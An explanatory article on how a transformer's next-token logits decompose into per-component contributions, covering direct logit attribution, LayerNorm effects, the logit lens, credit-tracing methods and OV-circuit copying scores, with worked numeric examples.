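# How the parts of a small transformer add up to its next-token prediction

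## From a sequence of tokens to a score for each possible next token

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Tokens are the items of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model they are word pieces, and in a model built for one task they may be digits, letters or board moves. Most vocabularies also include special tokens that mark structure, such as BOS for the beginning of a sequence. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities.

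Apart from a normalisation step, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each part of the network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic used this sum to work out what a trained transformer does. They studied very small models, with two layers at most. Earlier papers had noted much of the mathematics, and they did not present it as new. They contributed a way of using it to work out a model's algorithm from its weights.

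### One sequence through a one-layer model

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens (BOS, red, blue and green), and the task is to name a colour that has not appeared yet. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer on a task of this type. The input in our example is BOS, red, blue, so the right answer is green. The numbers are illustrative, but the steps are those of a real model.

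The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table learned in training. Many models add a second vector that depends on the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each position in the sequence. Every later component reads this vector and adds its output to it.

An attention head brings in information from other positions. To predict the token after blue, the head works at blue's position and can draw on BOS, red and blue. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each available position and turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for BOS, 0.4 for red and 0.4 for blue. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is a fixed matrix that converts each attended vector, and the head's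 output is the average of the converted vectors, weighted by attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two circuits are separable. Once the attention weight is fixed, a source token's contribution to the output depends only on that token. For the colour task, a useful OV circuit would convert red into a vector that lowers the logit of red. If it lowers that logit by 5 at full attention, it lowers it by 2 at a weight of 0.4.

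A layer usually has several heads. In standard descriptions, the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes it look like a single unit. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding each product to the stream, so each head contributes a separate term to the sum.

The MLP layer comes next and works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity lets a neuron respond to a combination, such as red and blue both being present.

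The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final residual stream, plus a bias if the model has one. At blue's position the final stream is the embedding of blue, plus the head's output, plus the MLP layer's output. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, and so

$$\text{logit}(v) = \sum_{c} o_c \cdot u_v + b_v$$

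where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, and $b_v$ is that token's bias. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the same sum for a model of any depth, with a term for every head and every MLP layer. The formula leaves out LayerNorm, a step in most models that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it.

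For the colour example, the sum might look like this:

| Component | red | blue | green | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of blue | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Attention head | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP layer | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Bias | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| **Logit** | **−2.0** | **−3.0** | **+2.0** | **−6.0** |

The top row is the direct path, from the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding. It carries no information about earlier tokens. A model with no layers would have only this path, and could at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the direct path still helps predict some of these pairs, such as "Barack" and "Obama", that don't follow from general rules of grammar.

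The table's rows add up exactly to the total, but they are not causally separate. The MLP layer's input includes the head's output, so removing the head would probably change the MLP row too.

### Why only differences between logits matter

The function that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes every value positive and the whole set sum to one:

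$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. In the example green gets 97.5%, red 1.8%, blue 0.7% and BOS 0.03%.

Adding 3 to all four logits changes no probability, because the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of $e^3$, which cancels. Equivalently, a token's log probability is its logit minus a normalising term, and, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, that term is the same for every token. A head that raises every logit by 3 therefore has no effect on the prediction. A head that raises the right answer's logit by 1 and its closest rival's by 2 makes the right answer less likely relative to that rival, despite its positive contribution to the right answer's logit.

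Dividing one token's probability by another's removes the normalising term altogether:

$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = z_a - z_b$$

The difference between two logits is thus the log odds between the two tokens. Green's logit is 4 higher than red's, so the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. Each component's contribution to that difference is its entry for green minus its entry for red: 0 from the embedding, 2 from the head, 2 from the MLP layer and 0 from the bias. The head contributes its 2 entirely by lowering red's logit. Adding 2 to the log odds multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the head and the MLP layer together multiply them by about 55.

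*RATIO* (2026) derives a measure of one token against all the others at once, which is the token's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. For green it is about 3.7, slightly less than green's lead over red, because blue and BOS also take a little probability. Unlike the lead over a single other token, this quantity does not split into one amount per component, because the other tokens' logits are exponentiated before they are added.

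### In what sense a contribution is evidence

Researchers often describe a component's contribution as evidence for or against a token. This usage only partly matches the precise meaning of "evidence" in statistics.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the basic identity that the log odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus the weight of that evidence. The weight is the log of the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. In their example, a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so its weight is log 2, about 0.7. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) connects the practice of adding such weights to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park.

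If the two hypotheses are "the next token is green" and "the next token is red", the sum of contributions has the same form. The bias looks like the starting odds, and each component's contribution looks like a weight of evidence.

But adding the separate weights gives the correct Bayesian answer only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given either answer to the question (*The Mathematics of Questions*, 2025). Otherwise, the weight of each new piece must account for the pieces already counted. For example, if a fever doubles the odds of flu, a second thermometer reading that confirms the fever adds almost nothing, but adding log 2 twice would quadruple the odds. Nothing in a transformer enforces this independence, and two heads can attend to the same earlier token and write overlapping information.

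*Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that networks often behave as if the condition held. In this account, separate circuits each make a forecast from one feature of the input, and the network adds their logits. Adding logits is the right way to combine well-calibrated forecasts based on information that does not overlap. Ten such forecasts, each giving odds of 2 to 1, would jointly justify odds of 1,024 to 1. The post presents this account as a useful first approximation but "not a theorem", and says it fails once a model or its features become at all complicated.

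*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows both additive computation and its limits in one-layer transformers trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps a running belief about the current state and revises it with each token, taking all earlier tokens into account. A single attention layer, which can't make these running revisions, computes something close to the long-run average belief plus a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only one seen. These corrections are differences between probabilities, not log odds, so their sum doesn't have the form of Bayes' rule. After attention, the geometry of the vectors visibly differed from that of the correct beliefs, and the MLP layer then transformed the vectors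 into a close match. The additive formula fitted the vectors after attention best when tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and less well outside that range.

Another reason to interpret contributions cautiously is that training optimizes their total, not how the components divide it. If two heads carry the same information, each may end up writing half of the required amount, or one may write all of it. Elhage and colleagues mention the extreme case, a head with a weight of zero because another head already does its job. So a contribution of 2 to the lead of green over red means that the component multiplied the odds by 7.4 within this particular sum, not that the information behind it would have the same effect by itself.

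### Which transformers count as small

Researchers have followed these sums furthest in two groups of models. The first group is transformers with one to eight layers, trained from scratch on a single artificial task such as sorting, counting, addition or a board game. A typical example is the model in Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a puzzle for interpretability researchers. It has two layers and 9,600 parameters, and is trained to count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The second group is the smallest public language models, mainly GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the small Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI.

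Larger transformers have almost the same structure, but their sums have more terms. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with one block, meaning one attention layer and the layers that go with it, and notes that GPT-2 is conceptually the same thing with 12 blocks in a row. The sum in the colour example has four terms. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so with the MLP layers, embeddings and bias, the score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens is a sum of close to 160 terms.

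Another advantage of a task-trained model is that it can have few enough possible inputs for a researcher to check a proposed explanation against all of them. The model in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* has one attention layer and one MLP layer and reads three tokens. Each of the first two is a number from 0 to 112 and the third never changes, so there are 12,769 possible inputs.

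It is less certain how much of this carries over to larger models. Elhage and colleagues chose to start with the simplest models and work up, and they saw similar attention heads in large ones. But they said they had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Tokens that a model has to keep down

At any position, most of the vocabulary is wrong, and the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The network therefore has to give each wrong token a logit well below the right one's, and a larger vocabulary needs a larger gap. If every wrong token's logit is 10 below the right one's, the right token gets 99.9% of the probability in a vocabulary of 22 tokens, but only 31% in a vocabulary of 50,000. Each wrong token is about 22,000 times less likely than the right one in both cases, but in the larger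 vocabulary there are enough of them to take the other 69% together.

Some tokens are never correct. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, an analysis of the counting model, lists the model's 22 tokens as ten letters, BOS, a marker called ANS that prompts for the answer, and ten counts from #1 to #10. Only a count can be the answer, so the other twelve tokens are wrong on every input, as BOS is in the colour example. A constant penalty is enough for such tokens, and a bias could supply it.

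Other tokens are correct only at certain positions. Qi and Zhong studied a one-layer sorting model whose sequences consist of BOS, ten unsorted digits, a marker called MOS, and then the same digits in order. A model that had to predict every token would need to give MOS the highest score after the tenth digit and a low score everywhere else. A constant penalty on MOS would fail because the contribution to its score has to change with position.

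The context can also rule out a token that would otherwise be a good answer, as red and blue are ruled out once they have appeared. In Sudoku, a 7 can't go in a cell if there is already a 7 in the same row, column or box. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports attention heads that lower the logits of digits already present in the part of the grid each head attends to. This penalty has to depend on which tokens came earlier, and only attention heads can carry that information to the current position.

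## Measuring what each component adds to a score

Direct logit attribution computes each component's term in the sum that makes up a logit. This term, called the component's direct contribution, is the amount the component's output adds to the logit through the unembedding, excluding any effect it has on later components. The method needs one run of the model and no training. Its results are easy to misread because a contribution to a single token's logit means little by itself, and because the method treats part of the final LayerNorm as a constant.

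### The steps of direct logit attribution

1. Run the model on the input and store the output of every component.
2. Take the outputs at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.
3. Apply the final LayerNorm to each output separately, using the scale from the full run.
4. Take the dot product of each result with the token's unembedding vector.
5. Add up the contributions and the bias, and check that the total equals the model's logit.

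The third step involves LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ, and adds a learned bias β. Subtracting the mean (centring) can be done separately for each component's output, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Multiplying every unembedding vector by γ in advance moves the weights into the unembedding. The bias β adds the same amount to a given token's logit on every input, so that amount can be included in the token's bias. These last two changes, called folding, leave the model's logits unchanged.

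The division by σ can't be folded, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, because σ depends on the whole residual stream and changes with every input. Direct logit attribution gets around this by freezing σ at its value in the full run. With $u'_v$ for the folded unembedding vector of token $v$ and $b'_v$ for its folded bias, component $c$ contributes

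$$A_c(v) = \frac{(o_c - \bar{o}_c)\cdot u'_v}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{logit}(v) = \sum_c A_c(v) + b'_v$$

where $\bar{o}_c$ is the mean of the entries of $o_c$. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The rest of the procedure is the same.

The check in step 5 catches missing terms, such as the bias that an attention layer adds to its heads' outputs. It can't show that the split is meaningful, because any way of dividing up the residual stream would pass.

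TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a source code listing from an interpretability library, includes an example that shows why step 2 matters. An eight-layer model reads "Why did the chicken cross the", and the code looks for the component that contributes most to " road". It prints the name of the fourth attention layer because of an indexing error. The code finds the largest value across all seven positions at once, then uses that value's place in the table as a component number. The largest value belongs to the embedding of " cross", at a position where the model predicts the word after "cross" rather than the word after "the".

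Components at earlier positions have no terms of their own in the sum. Whatever they contribute to the prediction reaches the last position through attention heads, and the method counts it under those heads. It also leaves out what later layers do with a component's output. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits, with LayerNorm left out, as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

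where $a$ is one head's output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ stands for the computation that follows. The first term is the direct contribution. The second includes the head's indirect effect, but also everything the later layers would have written without the head, so measuring the indirect effect takes a second run with the head removed or changed. The two effects can cancel: *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a first-layer head with large direct contributions and no direct effect on the predictions, in a model where later heads erase earlier output.

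### Why a contribution needs a comparison

Suppose a model with the vocabulary Ann, Bob, Cid and BOS has to choose between the three names. The numbers in this example are invented. The first four columns give each component's contribution to each logit. The last two compare Ann with Bob and with the average of all four tokens.

| Component | Ann | Bob | Cid | BOS | Ann minus Bob | Ann minus average |
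|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Head 0 | +3 | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Head 1 | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| **Logit** | **5** | **0** | **0** | **−6** | **+5** | **+5.25** |

Ann gets about 98.7% of the probability. Head 1 supplies all 5 points of Ann's lead over Bob by raising Ann's score by 2 and lowering Bob's by 3. Head 0 has a larger value in the Ann column, 3, but it raises Bob's score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the lead. Without head 1, Ann and Bob would get about 49% each.

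Head 0 still matters because it adds 3 to Ann's lead over Cid. Without it, Ann would fall to 87% and Cid would rise to 12%. Head 0 raises Ann and Bob relative to Cid, and the other head raises Ann relative to Bob. The Ann column can't show this because it leaves out the other tokens.

Researchers attribute a difference between two logits by replacing the unembedding vector in step 4 with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. TransformerLens accepts a list of incorrect tokens for this purpose. Its documentation warns that choosing the tokens is difficult and suggests also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

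When there is no obvious rival, the target token can be compared with the vocabulary average instead. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) subtracts the average of all the unembedding vectors from the target token's vector. In the example, this is enough to rank head 1 above head 0. But the average gives every token equal weight, however unlikely the token is. The direct path gets +0.5 for Ann even though it only lowers the logit of BOS, which was already very unlikely. For a small change in the logits, a token's log probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the changes in all the logits. BOS would count for almost nothing in that weighted average. Subtracting the vocabulary average therefore removes an arbitrary offset, but it doesn't give a component's exact effect on probability.

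The offset can be large. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-2's raw logits are around −100 and show how this affects AttnLRP, a method that passes an output score backward through the network and divides it among the input tokens. They tested the method by erasing tokens in order of their scores. If the scores are right, erasing the highest-scored tokens first should lower the probability of the answer faster than erasing the lowest-scored first. This happened in only 6% of cases when AttnLRP started from the raw logit, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the scores mostly reflected the −100 offset. It happened for 99% of sentences when AttnLRP started from the logit minus the vocabulary average.

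### What the frozen scale hides

Removing a component changes the size of the residual stream, and so it changes σ. If σ falls from 10 to 9.5, LayerNorm enlarges every remaining contribution by about 5%. Let $R_v$ be the sum of all the other components' contributions to token $v$ at the frozen scale, and let σ′ be the scale without component $c$. The change in the logit that $c$ makes at the last step, with LayerNorm recomputed, is then

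$$\text{DE}_c(v) = A_c(v) - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) R_v$$

Direct logit attribution omits the second term. If the other components sum to −100, the example's change in σ adds about 5.3 to the component's effect on the logit, so a head with a direct contribution of 1 would have a direct effect of about 6.3.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed LayerNorm, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution. The gap averaged 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

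They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that divide by a constant instead of by σ. Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained briefly after each replacement. In the converted GPT-2 Small the error was exactly zero, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The conversion raised the loss on a filtered set of text only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.88, so GPT-2 doesn't need a variable scale to predict text well. But the converted models are only similar to the originals, so an exact attribution in a converted model is only indirect evidence about the original.

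A 49% error on raw logits need not mean an equally large error on logit differences. Suppose the remaining components sum to −100 for the right answer and −104 for its rival. The change in σ adds 5.3 to the first logit and 5.5 to the second, so it alters the difference by only about 0.2. It scales all the gaps between tokens by the same factor, which makes the model more or less confident without changing the tokens' order. A component can have this effect while writing almost nothing that the unembedding converts into a preference for particular tokens, and direct logit attribution would then give it a contribution near zero.

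One experiment supports the milder view. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes a span of years with a later year than the first in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They projected the outputs of individual neurons, MLP layers and heads onto the vocabulary. They then repeated the analysis with path patching, which changes one component's output along a chosen route and compares two full sets of logits, each computed with its own LayerNorm scale. The results differed only in magnitude. The frozen scale did little harm to finding which components favour which tokens on this task, though the sizes of their effects were less reliable.

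### Splitting a head by source position and an MLP layer by neuron

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further without any new approximation. The term for source position $j$ is the attention weight times the contribution that position would make at full attention. Leaving out the centring, that is

$$A_{h,j}(v) = \frac{a_j\,(x_j W_{OV})\cdot u'_v}{\sigma}$$

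where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the normalised vector that the head reads at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix of its OV circuit. Head 1's row in the example could come from three earlier positions like this:

| Position attended to | Attention weight | Contribution at full attention (Ann, Bob, Cid, BOS) | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, −10) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
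| Ann | 0.4 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Bob | 0.5 | (0, −6, 0, 0) | (0, −3, 0, 0) |

Here 3 of the 5 points in Ann's lead over Bob come from attending to Bob.

Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for this product, because many heads in language models attend heavily to BOS even though it adds almost nothing to their output. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a head's credit among tokens, using prompts where GPT-2 Small has to name one of two people. BOS was the most credited token on 32% of the prompts when they used attention weight alone, and on none when they also took into account what each position wrote.

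An MLP layer splits by neuron in the same way. A neuron's contribution is

$$A_n(v) = \frac{n\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot u'_v)}{\sigma}$$

where $n$ is the neuron's activation, the result of its nonlinear function, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector. Ferrando and colleagues give both formulas in their primer, and both also work for a logit difference. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, so this turns 12 terms into 36,864. The split is exact, but it doesn't explain why a neuron had the activation it had. That depends on a nonlinear function of everything the earlier components wrote.

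By the tenth layer, the vector at Bob's position may also hold information from every token before it, so a contribution from that position may not come from Bob's own token. One remedy is to split the vector into the outputs that were added to form it and pass each through the head separately. The LessWrong post *Logit prisms* does this for a head in layer 15 of a language model predicting the capital of France. Among the outputs at the "France" position, the original embedding contributed most to the answer through that head. The head apparently extracted the capital directly from the embedding, and the same linear map worked for other countries too.

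### The logit lens

In a 2020 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced an older, related technique called the logit lens. It applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. The logit lens measures the combined effect of everything added up to that layer, rather than each addition separately as direct logit attribution does.

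If head 1 in the four-token example is in a later layer than head 0, the logit lens would show Ann, Bob and Cid tied at the start, then Ann and Bob tied at 3, and then Ann alone in the lead. This would show which layer breaks the tie, but if that layer had twelve heads, it wouldn't show which of them broke it.

The TransformerLens documentation applies the logit lens to the chicken prompt. Before the first layer, 4,442 tokens rank above " road". After each of the eight layers, the number is 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6. The prediction doesn't improve steadily. " road" drops about 300 places after the seventh layer, and the eighth more than reverses the drop. The ranks don't show whether the seventh layer lowered the score of " road" or raised the scores of its competitors, but measuring how much that layer adds to each of those tokens' scores would.

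The logit lens and attribution normalise differently, so subtracting one logit lens reading from the next doesn't give the attribution of the layer in between. TransformerLens recomputes the LayerNorm scale for each running total, while attribution uses the final scale throughout. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so the logit lens divides early totals by a smaller number and makes them look stronger than they are in the final sum. If both methods used the same fixed scale, the differences between readings would match the attributions.

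### Tracing credit back through the layers

Direct logit attribution credits only the components that write to the last position. If a late head copies a name that an early head marked as important, the late head gets all the credit. Several methods pass this credit further back, to earlier components or to the input tokens. Like direct logit attribution, they make the model additive by holding parts of it constant, but they have to hold more parts constant: the attention weights, the LayerNorm scales in every layer and, in some methods, the neuron activations.

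*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version, ALTI-Logit. It first splits each attention layer's contribution by source position, then estimates how much of the vector at each position came from each input token. For one layer, the estimate depends on how close each source's transformed vector is to the layer's result, and the shares at each position sum to one. Multiplying the tables of shares for successive layers gives the shares for the whole path.

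In one example, a model predicts "time". At one layer, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" accounts for half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its credit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The same calculation works for a difference between two logits. In a sentence where GPT-2 Small had to predict either "has" or "have", the calculation attributed the difference mainly to the subject, "report".

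ALTI-Logit's shares are never negative, so they can't represent a token that worked against something in an earlier layer. The method also reports the contributions of MLP layers but doesn't divide them among the tokens that led to them.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that ALTI-Logit's accuracy depends on the model. They used about 29,000 examples in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and checked how highly each method ranked the subject. Their score is the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a perfect method gets 1. They also found that the 2023 benchmark had treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.63 for AttnLRP.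 On Llama-3.2-1B the order reversed, with 0.62 for ALTI-Logit and 0.81 for AttnLRP. They couldn't explain the reversal. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave high credit to the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

#### Following each part forward

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from the input to the output. It divides the residual stream into parts, for example one per input token, and runs them through the model side by side. Each head applies its original attention weights to every part, and each normalisation step uses its original scale. The parts sum exactly to the original residual stream at every layer, so each part's final logits are its contribution to the model's logits.

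The MLP layers need an extra rule, because a neuron responds to the total and not to each part separately. DePass keeps the neuron's original activation and divides its output among the parts. The share of part $m$ is

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

where $a_m$ is the amount that part $m$ adds to the neuron's input. Two parts that add 3 and 1 get 88% and 12% of the output.

This rule guarantees that the parts sum to the whole, but nothing in the model's computation requires dividing the credit this way. A part that adds nothing to the neuron's input still gets a share, since $e^0$ is 1, and so does a part that lowers that input. If one part adds 3 and a hundred others add nothing, the formula gives the first only 17% of the credit. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the credit is right, and neither does the check in step 5.

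The better evidence comes from interventions. In Llama-2-13b-chat, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those picked by gradient-based or attention-based methods. Hong and colleagues also gave models misleading statements before a question, and used DePass to find the tokens that pushed the model's internal state towards untruthfulness. Masking those tokens raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on one set of questions from 10% to 43%. An earlier masking method raised it to 26%, and accuracy without the misleading statements was 58%. DePass beat the earlier method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

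#### Following credit backward through heads and neurons

UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, starts with each component's direct contribution, measured against the vocabulary average or a rival token, and passes it back as credit. It first divides a head's credit among its source positions and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, according to what each wrote. It then passes the credit to the earlier components that made the head attend to that position, supplied the information it copied, or activated the neuron. The method repeats these steps until the credit reaches the embeddings, and it needs one run of the model.

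Dividing credit in proportion to signed amounts is unstable when the amounts nearly cancel. If two components add +10 and −9 to a neuron's input, the total is 1, so they would get 10 times and −9 times the neuron's credit. These factors multiply across layers. Chen and colleagues limit them by keeping the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute amounts. In this example that minimum is 15.2, so the shares become about 0.66 and −0.59. Without the limit, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance. The limit does lose some credit wherever amounts cancel heavily, so the credit at the embeddings no longer sums exactly to the starting score.

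Researchers tested UNPACK on short texts that name two people, mention one again as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient's name. If Alice and Bob visit a shop and Bob then hands over a drink, the answer is Alice. Earlier researchers had used path patching to identify which heads in GPT-2 Small feed into which others on this task. For three of these known connections, UNPACK found the expected type of earlier head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. However, this ranking left out layer 0, the model's first layer. Including it made some ranks worse, because its components also received high credit.

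To test whether that credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues ran matched prompts in which no name repeats, which leaves no repeated name to rule out. They counted how often each component still appeared among the sources of a connection. Components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the strongest other components dropped by at most 19 points. Layer-0 components hardly changed, whether or not they belonged to the circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer 0 behaves like a bias, contributing whether or not the task is present.

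A component can add the same amount to the score on every prompt and still be necessary for the model's predictions. In tests on the Pythia models, cutting the MLP layers off from the token embeddings ruined the predictions at every model size. But a constant contribution can't explain why the model predicted Alice rather than Bob on a particular prompt.

The choice of matched prompt determines what the comparison can show. In the four-token example, a prompt that reverses the roles of Ann and Bob might leave head 0's row unchanged and turn head 1's into (−3, 2, 0, −1), which would identify head 1 as the component that favors one name over the other. A prompt with different names would change head 0's row too, because head 0 makes Ann and Bob candidates. Some tasks have no suitable matched prompt. Chen and colleagues had none for the greater-than task, so they could not separate the credit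 due to the task from the credit that layer 0 receives on every input.

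## How an attention head raises some tokens and lowers others

An attention head can lower a token's logit only through its OV circuit. The attention weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive, and the head's contribution to a logit is a weighted average of what the OV circuit would write at full attention to each position. If attending only to Ann would add 5 to a logit and attending only to Bob would add 1, any split of attention between the two adds between 1 and 5. A strongly negative score in the QK circuit only makes a position's attention weight small, which brings that position's contribution close to zero.

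Some newer designs allow negative attention weights, and *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes two. Cog Attention applies the softmax to the absolute values of the attention scores and then restores their signs, so a head can subtract what it reads at a position. The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. In an ordinary transformer, whether what a head reads at a position raises or lowers a token's logit depends only on the OV circuit and the vector it reads.

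### The token-by-token matrix

A head in the first layer reads token embeddings directly, so one table can list everything it might write. The table is the product of the embedding matrix, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix:

$$M = W_E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $v$ of $M$, written $M_{t,v}$, is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $v$ when it attends only to token $t$. The head's total contribution to the logits is the average of the rows for the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. $M$ leaves out LayerNorm and the position embeddings.

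The head in the colour example, which lowers the logit of any colour it attends to, would have this table:

| Attended token | red | blue | green | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weights of 0.4 on red, 0.4 on blue and 0.2 on BOS, the weighted average of the rows is −2 for red, −2 for blue and 0 for the rest, as before.

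The diagonal shows how attending to a token changes that token's logit. A head copies the tokens it attends to if its diagonal is positive and suppresses them if it is negative. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case of copying in 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The diagonal entries of their OV tables are about 21.7 higher than the other entries on average, and for every number above about 6 the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a head with a negative diagonal, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten tokens that this head lowers most.

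Other patterns lie off the diagonal. Ferrando and colleagues describe successor heads, which attend to an item such as "Monday" and raise the logit of the next item in the series. Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy words that can be tokenized in two ways. The name "Ralph" is a single token, " Ralph", when it follows a space, but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". The head in effect copies the name, but it does so through the entry in the row for " Ralph" and the column for "alph".

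For heads in later layers, the table is only an approximation, because the vector at a position no longer represents just that position's token. Researchers often use the output of the first MLP layer instead of the raw embedding, as *Copy Suppression* does.

### A score for copying

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarise it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them. The copying score is

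$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. The score is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. It is close to 0 for a large random matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the score is always a real number.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Suppose attending to A adds 4 to A and 1 to B, and attending to B adds 1 to A and 4 to B. The combination (1, 1) becomes (5, 5), and the combination (1, −1) becomes (3, −3). The eigenvalues are 5 and 3, and the score is 8/8 = 1. Other tables give other scores:

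| Row for A | Row for B | Eigenvalues | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 5, 3 | 1 | copies both |
| (−4, −1) | (−1, −4) | −5, −3 | −1 | suppresses both |
| (4, 0) | (0, −2) | 4, −2 | 0.33 | copies A, suppresses B |
| (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 3*i*, −3*i* | 0 | A raises B, B lowers A |

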